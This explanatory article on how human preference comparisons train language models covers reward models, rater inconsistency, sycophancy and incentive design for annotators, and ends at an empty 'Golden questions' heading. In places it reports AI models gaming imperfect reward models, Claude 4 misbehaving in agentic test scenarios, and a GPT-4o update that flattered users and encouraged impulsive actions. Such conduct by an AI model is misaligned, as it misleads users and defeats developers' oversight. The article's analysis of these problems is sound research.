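# Biases and Incentives in Collecting Human Preferences for AI Training

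## How human comparisons become a training signal

Human preference data are records of people judging which of several AI model outputs is better. Developers of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these records to shape how a model answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer fits a scoring function to the judgments and then trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Raters (also called annotators, labelers or evaluators) make these judgments. A comparison is one recorded judgment that response A is better than response B for a given prompt.

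Human comparisons come late in a model's training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of documents, which makes it good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant. Developers then usually train it on model answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that written answers are expensive and that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity rarely have one correct response. Most people can tell which of two drafts is better even if they couldn't write the ideal one. Comparing drafts is therefore easier than writing them, but each comparison carries very little information, and the rest of training has to work with that limited information.

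### From a click to a score

Liu and colleagues use a real prompt from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training set stores this comparison as a triple of the prompt, the winning response and the losing one. The triple is the same whether the rater cared about the right name, the full sentence, the caveat or just the length.

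*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that later work used as a template. The team hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. When the team shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as if they were independent, the scoring function overfitted, so they processed each prompt's comparisons together instead. The criteria for a better response also changed between stages. Raters had to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of it in the final evaluations, so the same person could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

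The developer next fits a reward model, a learned function *r* that gives each prompt *x* and response *y* a single score. Engineers typically take a pre-trained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a number. To connect scores with clicks they need an assumption about how the one leads to the other, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

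$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The difference is 1.1, e to the power −1.1 is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is 75 percent. Scores of 101.5 and 100.4 would give the same 75 percent. Since only differences matter, the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

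Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Formally, the developer minimises the logistic loss, where *y⁺* is the response that won a comparison and *y⁻* the one that lost:

$$L(r) = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

For each comparison, the formula takes the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice and flips the sign. It then adds up the results. With the scores above, a rater who picks Ramaphosa adds about 0.29 to the total. A rater who picks Zuma adds 1.39, so a confident wrong prediction adds much more than a right one.

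Suppose four raters see this pair and three choose Ramaphosa. If there is no other data, the loss is smallest at a gap of 1.1, where the formula returns three in four. Two different groups of raters could produce that result. All four may want the fuller answer, with raters like them clicking wrongly a quarter of the time, or three may want the fuller answer while the fourth really does prefer two-word replies. Standard methods assume the first explanation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how these methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. It argues that where people truly disagree, fitting a reward model is both estimation and a way of combining votes.

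### From the score to the trained model

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, and write it π: a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt. No rater takes part in this stage. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For InstructGPT this stage ran on 31,000 prompts without a single human label. The objective is

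$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here E[*r*(*x*,*y*)] is the average score of the policy's own responses across the training prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_base, and is zero if they have not changed. The developer sets β, and a smaller β penalizes this change more heavily. The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses and get no better at the actual task.

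If training reached the exact optimum, each response's new probability would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e to the power β*r*. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give the Ramaphosa and the Zuma answers, and ignore all others. With β at 1, the gap of 1.1 turns even odds into three to one, which matches the raters' split. With β at 5, the odds become about 245 to one. A quarter of the raters chose the short answer, but users would see it roughly four times in a thousand. That is good when the question has a right answer, but less obviously good when it is a matter of taste or politics. Halpern and colleagues point out that small errors in the scores can grow large in the same way.

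Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this method puts the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses directly into the loss. It still learns from the same comparisons, so doubts about the data apply here too.

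The signal is strong despite its flaws. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Three leaps beyond the data

A reward model that only reproduced the judgments in its dataset would be useless, since users will write new prompts and the model will produce new responses. Halpern and colleagues say the judgments have to generalise to unrated responses, to prompts outside the sample, and to people who weren't asked.

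In its simplest form, a reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized model) and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Each comparison used in training shifts the weights, which changes the score of every response with similar features. The model can therefore score responses that no one has ranked, but its mistakes can also spread to them. If correct names and polite caveats usually appear together in the winning answers, the weights may raise the score for caveats, and the policy can then get a high score by attaching caveats to wrong names. Developers can reduce such errors by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

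Anthropic documented a failure on new prompts in a May 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog. Claude 4 had behaved badly in Agentic Misalignment, a set of test scenarios in which the model uses software tools as well as chatting. After considering several explanations, the company attributed this largely to a gap in its training data. The great majority of Claude 4's alignment training had used ordinary chat-based RLHF data with no examples of tool use. Such data had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but what Claude 4 learned from it did not carry over to the test scenarios.

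A reward model trained on raters' comparisons must ultimately generalize to the target population, the people whose preferences the developer wants the model to reflect. Ouyang and colleagues tested a smaller step, from some raters to others. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and checked the predictions on the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, against 72.4 percent for the raters in the training set. The drop was small, but all five groups had been hired through the same process. The result is decent evidence that one contractor's preferences can substitute for another's, but little evidence that contractors' preferences can substitute for users'. The team wrote that its procedure aligned the model to a "specific group of people", mostly its raters and researchers. Individual comparisons could also differ from users' preferences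 before any averaging, because the raters had not written the prompts and had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted.

### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

Human judges no longer supply the whole training signal. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model judges responses by them. When a program can check the work, developers can skip judgment and reward the model when its code runs or its answer is correct.

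Most work has no objective test of quality. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on workers who train AI systems to do their old jobs, contrasts code, which either compiles or doesn't, with financial analysis and advertising copy, which no such test can judge. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed grading criteria. One of them, an out-of-work content marketer whom the report calls Katya, spent several hours per task writing sample requests, ideal answers and long lists of what made an answer ideal. She was then assigned to rate real chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Like clicks on a preferred answer, these newer written criteria record somebody's opinion of what good work looks like.

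Company documents confirm that comparisons are still used but give little detail. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family, as does Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", although the stated aim of post-training is conformity with the values in the company's constitution. Anthropic (2026) adds that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from users' feedback. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer, referring to user interactions and to data from vendors and experienced professionals without mentioning comparisons by name.

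*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes further than the companies do, claiming that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Outsiders can't easily establish what share of the training signal comes from people choosing between responses. Comparisons probably now matter most where nothing can check the answer automatically, as with advice, style and contested topics. Raters are also most likely to disagree in these areas. AI-written feedback has the same problem because, as Halpern and colleagues note, people still have to agree on the principles and decide what happens when those principles conflict.

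### Four questions inside the word "bias"

People who call preference data biased may mean any of four problems, and fixing one often doesn't help with the others. The problems are easy to confuse because the recorded data, a prompt with a winning and a losing response, looks the same whichever problem it has.

Raters sometimes have to choose between two responses when they have no preference. For example, a rater who does not know Portuguese inheritance law might be shown two well-written explanations of it. She cannot tell which is correct, does not like either one more, and has no button for saying so. She clicks the one on the left, and the dataset records her click as a preference.

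A rater may also have a preference and misreport it. Suppose a man reads two answers about rent control and thinks the balanced one is better, but clicks the one-sided one because he wants the finished model to argue for his side. Carelessness belongs in the same category, since a colleague paid per comparison might click without reading. Unlike the woman in Ohio, either of them could have given an honest answer if he had wanted to or had taken the trouble.

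Training also has to combine sincere reports that conflict. Suppose ten raters judge two replies to someone who wonders whether to confront a father about his drinking. Six slightly prefer the blunt reply, and four find it cruel, but one reply has to score higher. Under ideal conditions, training with the Bradley–Terry loss orders responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Hiring more careful raters would not remove the disagreement, because nobody is lying or guessing.

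Finally, the developer may have asked the wrong people, or asked them about the wrong things. Suppose a company pays university students to compare answers to homework questions, then sells the resulting model to care homes, where residents ask it about their medicines. The students had real preferences, reported them honestly and mostly agreed with each other, and the reward model predicts their choices very well. But nobody has checked whether the reward model can recognise a good answer to a resident's question about a new prescription.

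## When a recorded choice does not express a preference

A woman who has just lost her job asks a chatbot what to do. Response A lists the deadlines for claiming benefits, and response B mostly consoles her. A rater clicks A. He may have thought A was better, but several other things could have led him to click it.

A rater who chose A may have wanted B and hit the wrong button. This is random error, which is equally likely to favour either response. Or he may lean towards long answers whatever they contain, and A was longer. This is systematic bias, which pushes choices the same way every time. A rater with no view about the pair, such as one comparing answers about Portuguese inheritance law, records a non-attitude. A constructed preference is a judgment a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so he might notice the deadlines today and the kindness next week. Raters can also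 interpret the criterion differently. When asked which response is more "helpful", one may take the word to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive. Both are sincere and would choose the same way tomorrow, but they are applying different criteria.

Survey researchers have worried since 1964 that recorded answers may not express preferences. That year, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often had little relation to each other. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training and argue that developers should find out whether recorded choices express preferences before debating how to combine them.

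### What more raters can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable judgments is to collect more of them, which works when the errors are random. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A and everyone misclicks one time in ten. On average, A will get 63 votes from raters who prefer it and 3 from raters who prefer B, for a total of 66. Adding raters won't bring A's share back to 70%, but it will make A more likely to win the majority. On a numerical scale, where overshoots and undershoots cancel out, the average itself approaches the correct value as more raters are added.

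*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people will tolerate advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half separately. Reliability between the halves was 0.975 when the answers labelled the advertising and 0.966 when they didn't, where 1 would be perfect. The estimates therefore contained very little random error, but a bias that everyone shared would have affected both halves and left the figures just as high.

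Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors fade as the dataset grows if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction remains however many raters are added. They suggest that distress could cause such a shift, since people who label disturbing material for weeks may come to reward different answers, and may do so together. They have no data for this hypothesis, but the statistical point holds whether or not it is correct.

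The effect of non-attitudes depends on how raters choose when they have no view. Suppose 40 of 100 raters have a view and favor response A over B by 30 to 10. If the other 60 split evenly, A still wins 60 to 40, but the score gap under the Bradley–Terry model drops from 1.1 to 0.4, which understates the preference of the raters who have one. If the 60 instead lean towards whichever answer looks longer, and 42 of them pick B, then B wins 52 to 48, even though the raters with a view chose A three to one.

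Constructed preferences average out across raters only if different people notice different things. If a question's wording leads everyone to notice the same detail, adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to that wording, but not a better answer to the underlying question. Different readings of the criterion don't average out at all. If 60 percent of raters take "helpful" to mean informative, the more informative response wins 60 to 40 whether there are a hundred raters or a million, and the result mostly measures how raters interpret the word.

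### Asking the same person twice

A single click can't show whether the person had a preference, but asking them again helps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had actually asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 51 times, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better."

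Ten people is a small sample, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so some of the 32 percent were not reversals. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason than a hired rater to know what they wanted.

Ignoring ties, a 68 percent match between two sittings could arise in different ways. It would occur if every participant picked a favourite four times in five (0.8² + 0.2²), but also if 36 percent of the choices were completely fixed and the other 64 percent were coin tosses. Training on the choices makes sense in the first case, where each one comes from a real but weak preference, but in the second most of them reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this problem for the whole family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, because these models treat both cases as noisy preferences.

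People judge some things more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then rescored some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat score fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Similarity judgments may be more consistent because raters can look for similarity in the text itself.

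### Greetings, reactors and 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in the scores people gave to answers in PRISM and in a second public dataset, PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. No one in PluriHarms saw the same prompt twice, so the team looked for near-duplicates. They used a program that turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. They then kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was above 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where identical prompts would score 1. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

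By that measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms.

Neither headline rate is very solid. When the team counted a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 54.9 percent, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and the team itself judged that four of those pairs should get different scores. One pair consists of a question about how a school records and shares grades and a question about what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Raters scored the second 22.7 points more harmful on average, a sensible difference that the 15-point rule counts as inconsistency. The team's more useful analysis counted only gaps above 30 points between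 equivalent prompts, and gaps above 15 points in the wrong direction between unequal ones. That left 78 cases out of 673, or 11.6 percent.

For PRISM, the team then kept only cases where the same person had scored the same model's same response to the same prompt more than once. This gave 44 cases, with scores 15 to 90 points apart and a mean gap of 35. The researchers sorted these by hand, considering the kind of content, whether the response was plainly good or bad, how the scores moved, whether the criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

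| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (misreading or confusion about the task) | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good got 63 and 85 |

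The greeting is a good example, but the table is weaker evidence than it seems. The team picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The team also supports its classification by noting that all 18 cases of generic content were non-attitudes, but content was one of the things they classified by, so this result was almost inevitable. The scores may also be inconsistent because PRISM showed users rival answers to the same prompt. A user might fairly give a plain greeting 10 beside a charming one and 100 beside gibberish.

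That last possibility matters because RLHF mostly uses comparisons. Someone whose scores vary widely might still pick the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than answering the abstract questions Converse studied. But the 68 percent from the memory study suggests that comparisons are inconsistent too.

PluriHarms gives the cleaner evidence on how wording affects ratings. Two of its prompts ask how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power by manipulating boron, one while ignoring alarms and the other while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first at 100 and the second at 0. Across the three pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

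These pairs also show when averaging helps. On a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22 percent of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the two means were 48.2 and 49.3 because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24 percent changed their scores that much, but most of the movement went one way. The means were 79.6 and 64.7, and a bigger panel would only have confirmed the 15-point gap. The two reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent, since "maximize reactor power output" might sound to a layperson like an efficiency question, but raters would then still be responding to how a request sounds, which is roughly what the team claims.

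### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

The paper's most consequential numbers rest on a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the team then computed

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

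A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the rater scored. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than raters above it, and the correlation between the ratio and mean harm was −0.65. The team concludes that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, because less consistent raters are also more permissive.

That may be so, but this ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. A rater who scores a mild question about self-harm 20 and a severe one 95 raises her ratio by telling them apart, while one who scores every question in the theme 95 looks consistent. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, so low variance would go with high harm even if all raters were equally careful.

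Next the team simulated panels of five raters, calling a prompt harmful if the majority scored it above 50. They compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from one half of the pool. The paper reports that filtering out high-inconsistency raters flips the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts. An appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the low-ratio half votes and 11 when only the high-ratio half votes, but doesn't show how the 18.6 percent follows. Some labels would flip with any random half of the raters, so inconsistency doesn't explain all the flips. Filtering makes the labels stricter, but nobody has established that the stricter labels are right.

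The simplest rival explanation for these inconsistencies is inattention. A bored rater, paid per item, might give "Hello" a random score. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording, which we wouldn't expect from carelessness alone. The second point is weaker than it looks, because inattention can also vary with content, and people probably skim greetings more than arguments about slavery. It is very hard to tell from the data alone whether a rater wasn't reading or had read and had no view.

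A more technical objection is that better noise models could solve the problem. A developer can fit a model that gives each rater a separate reliability and each item a separate difficulty. The team agrees that such tools exist, but says the cases need different treatment. It recommends dropping non-attitudes, improving the questions behind constructed preferences, and repairing the interfaces behind artefacts. It adds that ordinary noise models cope badly with errors that are biased in one direction. The argument for separate treatment seems to me only partly right, because a sufficiently rich model with repeated items could learn to discount random answers. But no model can tell the cases apart if each person judged each pair only once, as in most preference datasets.

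Nobody has shown that filtering produces a better model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. After its repeat results, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments, and its reward model then predicted 72.8 percent of choices. But it dropped the less reliable judgments from the test data as well as the training data, so the figure can't show that dropping them helped.

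### Tests for repetition, wording and order

A developer can check how stable a rater's judgments are with a repetition test, which involves showing the rater the same item again and recording how often the answers match. If the rater chose between two responses at random, the answers would match about 50 percent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't just remember their earlier answers. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Even 20 repeats give only a rough measure of one rater's consistency, since someone answering at random would match on 14 or more about 6 percent of the time.

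The framing test rewords an item without changing its substance and checks whether the rater's judgment changes. The rewording takes care, since "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are different questions, and a changed answer would not show a framing effect. The order test swaps the positions of the two responses. If the rater picks the left one both times, position determined the choice.

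The two raters who disagree about "helpful" would both score perfectly on all three tests, because the tests compare each rater's choices only with his own. The rater who reads it as informative picks the list of deadlines on Monday, again on Friday, and again when it moves to the other side of the screen. The rater who reads it as supportive picks the consolation just as consistently.

To tell whether a recorded choice expresses a preference, a developer has to compare people or talk to them. One statistical method, differential item functioning, checks whether groups that otherwise judge alike differ on particular items. Interviews are cruder but probably more informative. Disagreement alone is not enough to identify the cause, which can be error, different interpretations or different values. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis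 of two preference datasets in which over 30 percent of examples showed disagreement, and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those.

### Biases that careful raters share

A rater who always favours the answer that flatters the user would pass all three tests too. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting behaviour in a model, endorsing the user's beliefs even when they are false. They suspected early on that the comparisons contributed to it. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant.

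Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how training amplifies a small bias of this kind. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Raters are nearly indifferent, picking the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, which gives it a score advantage of 0.2. The trained model agrees 23 percent of the time when β, the strength of optimisation, is 1, 41 percent when β is 5, and 65 percent when β is 10.

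With many possible answers, the direction depends on an average over all pairs of one agreeing response *y*₁ and one correcting response *y*₀:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when *B* is positive, and weak optimisation then makes the policy more sycophantic. Because *B* averages log-odds, a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, there might be ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correction. Nine of the agreeing answers each beat the correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is very bad and beats it only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but *B* is about −0.09, so the reward model favours the correction on average.

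To test whether real reward models favour agreement or correction, the team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and correction the higher score on the rest. The team then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment didn't measure the raters whose choices trained those reward models, and some of the higher scores for agreement could come from reward models that failed to recognise a correct answer.

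The proposed fix subtracts a penalty from the score whenever the response endorses a false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of 0.2 exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. The fix requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, which is hard when the user only hints at the belief.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, since people who share a misconception will tend to reward it. In the best-known case, users judged answers to their own prompts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update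 had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the combination of this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Since several changes shipped together, it is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Asking more users whether they liked the answers would not have caught the problem, because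 they did like them.

Evidence on length is harder to interpret. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared the verdicts of AI judges with those of human annotators. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the AI judges favoured the longer one by 9.1 percentage points more than the humans did, but this difference disappeared when the lengths were similar. This comparison shows little about how much the humans themselves favour length, although they chose longer responses especially often in Hindi. Longer answers also tend to contain more, so preferring them may be reasonable. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to pad an answer without adding content.

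Side-by-side comparisons also favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, according to a survey of the field cited by Xu and colleagues. One likely reason is that a rater who can't check a claim about inheritance law can still see which answer sounds confident and has tidy headings. But clear organisation does make an answer better, and a confident tone is a fault only when the confidence is misplaced.

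### What raters believe about the model

Even an attentive rater with settled tastes may be judging what they believe the system can do, as well as what is on the screen. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slow one inland. Raters who all want to arrive quickly and safely will prefer the cliff road if they trust the car and the inland road if they expect it to swerve.

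The team tested this with videos of simulated driving. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), a small effect. The group that saw neither video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence, so it may not describe their more hesitant choices.

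Raters' wrong beliefs about an agent can make the trained system worse. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated grid with cliffs moved at random half the time. Its average return was −8.45 when trained on labels from simulated raters who assumed it was flawless, and −7.36 when the raters knew about the fault. A flawless agent averaged 7.92 when raters knew it was flawless, and 3.47 when they thought it moved at random half the time. But an agent that moved at random one time in ten did better when raters assumed it was flawless than when they knew about the fault.

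Something similar may happen with chat models. A rater who thinks chatbots invent drug doses might choose the reply that says to ask a pharmacist, even when the other reply gives the correct dose. Driving videos can't show how often this happens with chat models. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current model's behavior, including its failures, before they start judging. A developer who showed them only the successes would be manipulating their choices.

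## Raters who save effort, and how to pay for honest answers

OpenAI relies on contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, with more than ten thousand people on some projects. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several were fired for letting an AI do the work. One of them told Cox they "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it catches using AI to complete a task. Under internal instructions, reviewers must not use AI-detection software, which is described as unreliable, or tell raters what revealed their AI use. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, said they either chose at random without concentrating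 or deliberately chose the worst answer.

The raters in this section care only about pay and time, not about what the model learns. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The company wants raters to read carefully, but it sees only their clicks, and a careless click looks the same as a careful one. Raters who choose the worst answer on purpose are trying to influence the model, which calls for different remedies.

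Working conditions give raters good reasons to hurry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for time without tasks. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, so some poor ratings probably come from raters who were trying to do well. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British rater, John, who earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for the 12 hours he spent on training, which lowered his real wage to $11.25 an hour.

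Others earn more. A rater on the platform Outlier told Nieman Lab that most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour, and beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* puts the rate for professionals on one project at $50 or more. But a higher rate doesn't remove the incentive to hurry if the company pays by the task. Suppose it pays $1.25 per comparison, which is $15 an hour for someone who takes five minutes on each. A rater who takes eight minutes because she checks the facts earns $9.38 an hour, while one who picks an answer after a minute earns $75.

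### A few checks and a bonus

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the situation with a principal–agent model, the standard economic model of someone who hires another person and can't watch them work. The company moves first and announces a base wage, a test and a bonus for passing it. The rater then privately chooses a quality η between 0 and 1, the share of comparisons she actually reads. On the rest she tosses a coin. The company checks *n* of her comparisons, and each one passes with probability

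$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where *c* measures how informative a check is. If *c* is 0, careful and careless raters pass equally often, and if it is 1, a rater who reads everything always passes. The rater gets the bonus if at least *k* checks pass. She chooses η by weighing her expected pay against the effort, and the company designs the contract knowing that she will do so, and that she can also turn the job down.

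Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent and *c* is 0.8, so a rater who reads everything passes nine checks in ten. Her chance of the bonus is then as follows.

| Share of comparisons she reads | 10 checks, 8 must pass | 100 checks, 80 must pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | practically 0 |
| Half | 38% | 2% |
| 90 percent | 85% | 96% |
| All | 93% | 99.9% |

With ten checks, about one in eighteen random clickers gets the bonus. Suppose the bonus is $100, and a rater values the time and effort of reading the whole batch properly at $80. Reading everything earns her $93 on average, or $13 after subtracting the value of her effort, while random clicking earns her $5.50 on average for no effort. If she values the effort at more than about $88, random clicking becomes the better choice, and the company gets worthless data and rarely pays a bonus.

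A hundred checks rule out random clicking, but a rater can still gain by skipping a little, because one who reads everything is almost certain to pass. If reading the whole batch costs her $80 in effort, she does best by reading about 91 percent of it, which leaves her with about $24.50 on average instead of the $20 she would keep by reading it all. The company could raise the pass mark, but then some careful raters would miss the bonus through bad luck.

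Liu, Wang and colleagues show that this trimming makes bonuses less efficient than earlier theory suggested. If raters could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the company's loss from not seeing their quality would shrink exponentially as it added checks. When raters can trim effort by any amount, the loss under a bonus contract shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of checks. If the company instead pays a little for every passed check, the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/*n*, because the incentive continues after a rater is safely over the pass mark. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to about a quarter with pay per passed check, and to about 44 percent with a bonus.

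When raters are paid per passed check, a random clicker still passes half of the checks. To make reading worthwhile, the company has to make a large part of the wage depend on the checks, which usually means lowering base pay. In the model, wages can vary enough for this. But John was earning only a few cents above the British minimum wage before his unpaid training, which left almost no room to lower his base pay.

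### Golden questions

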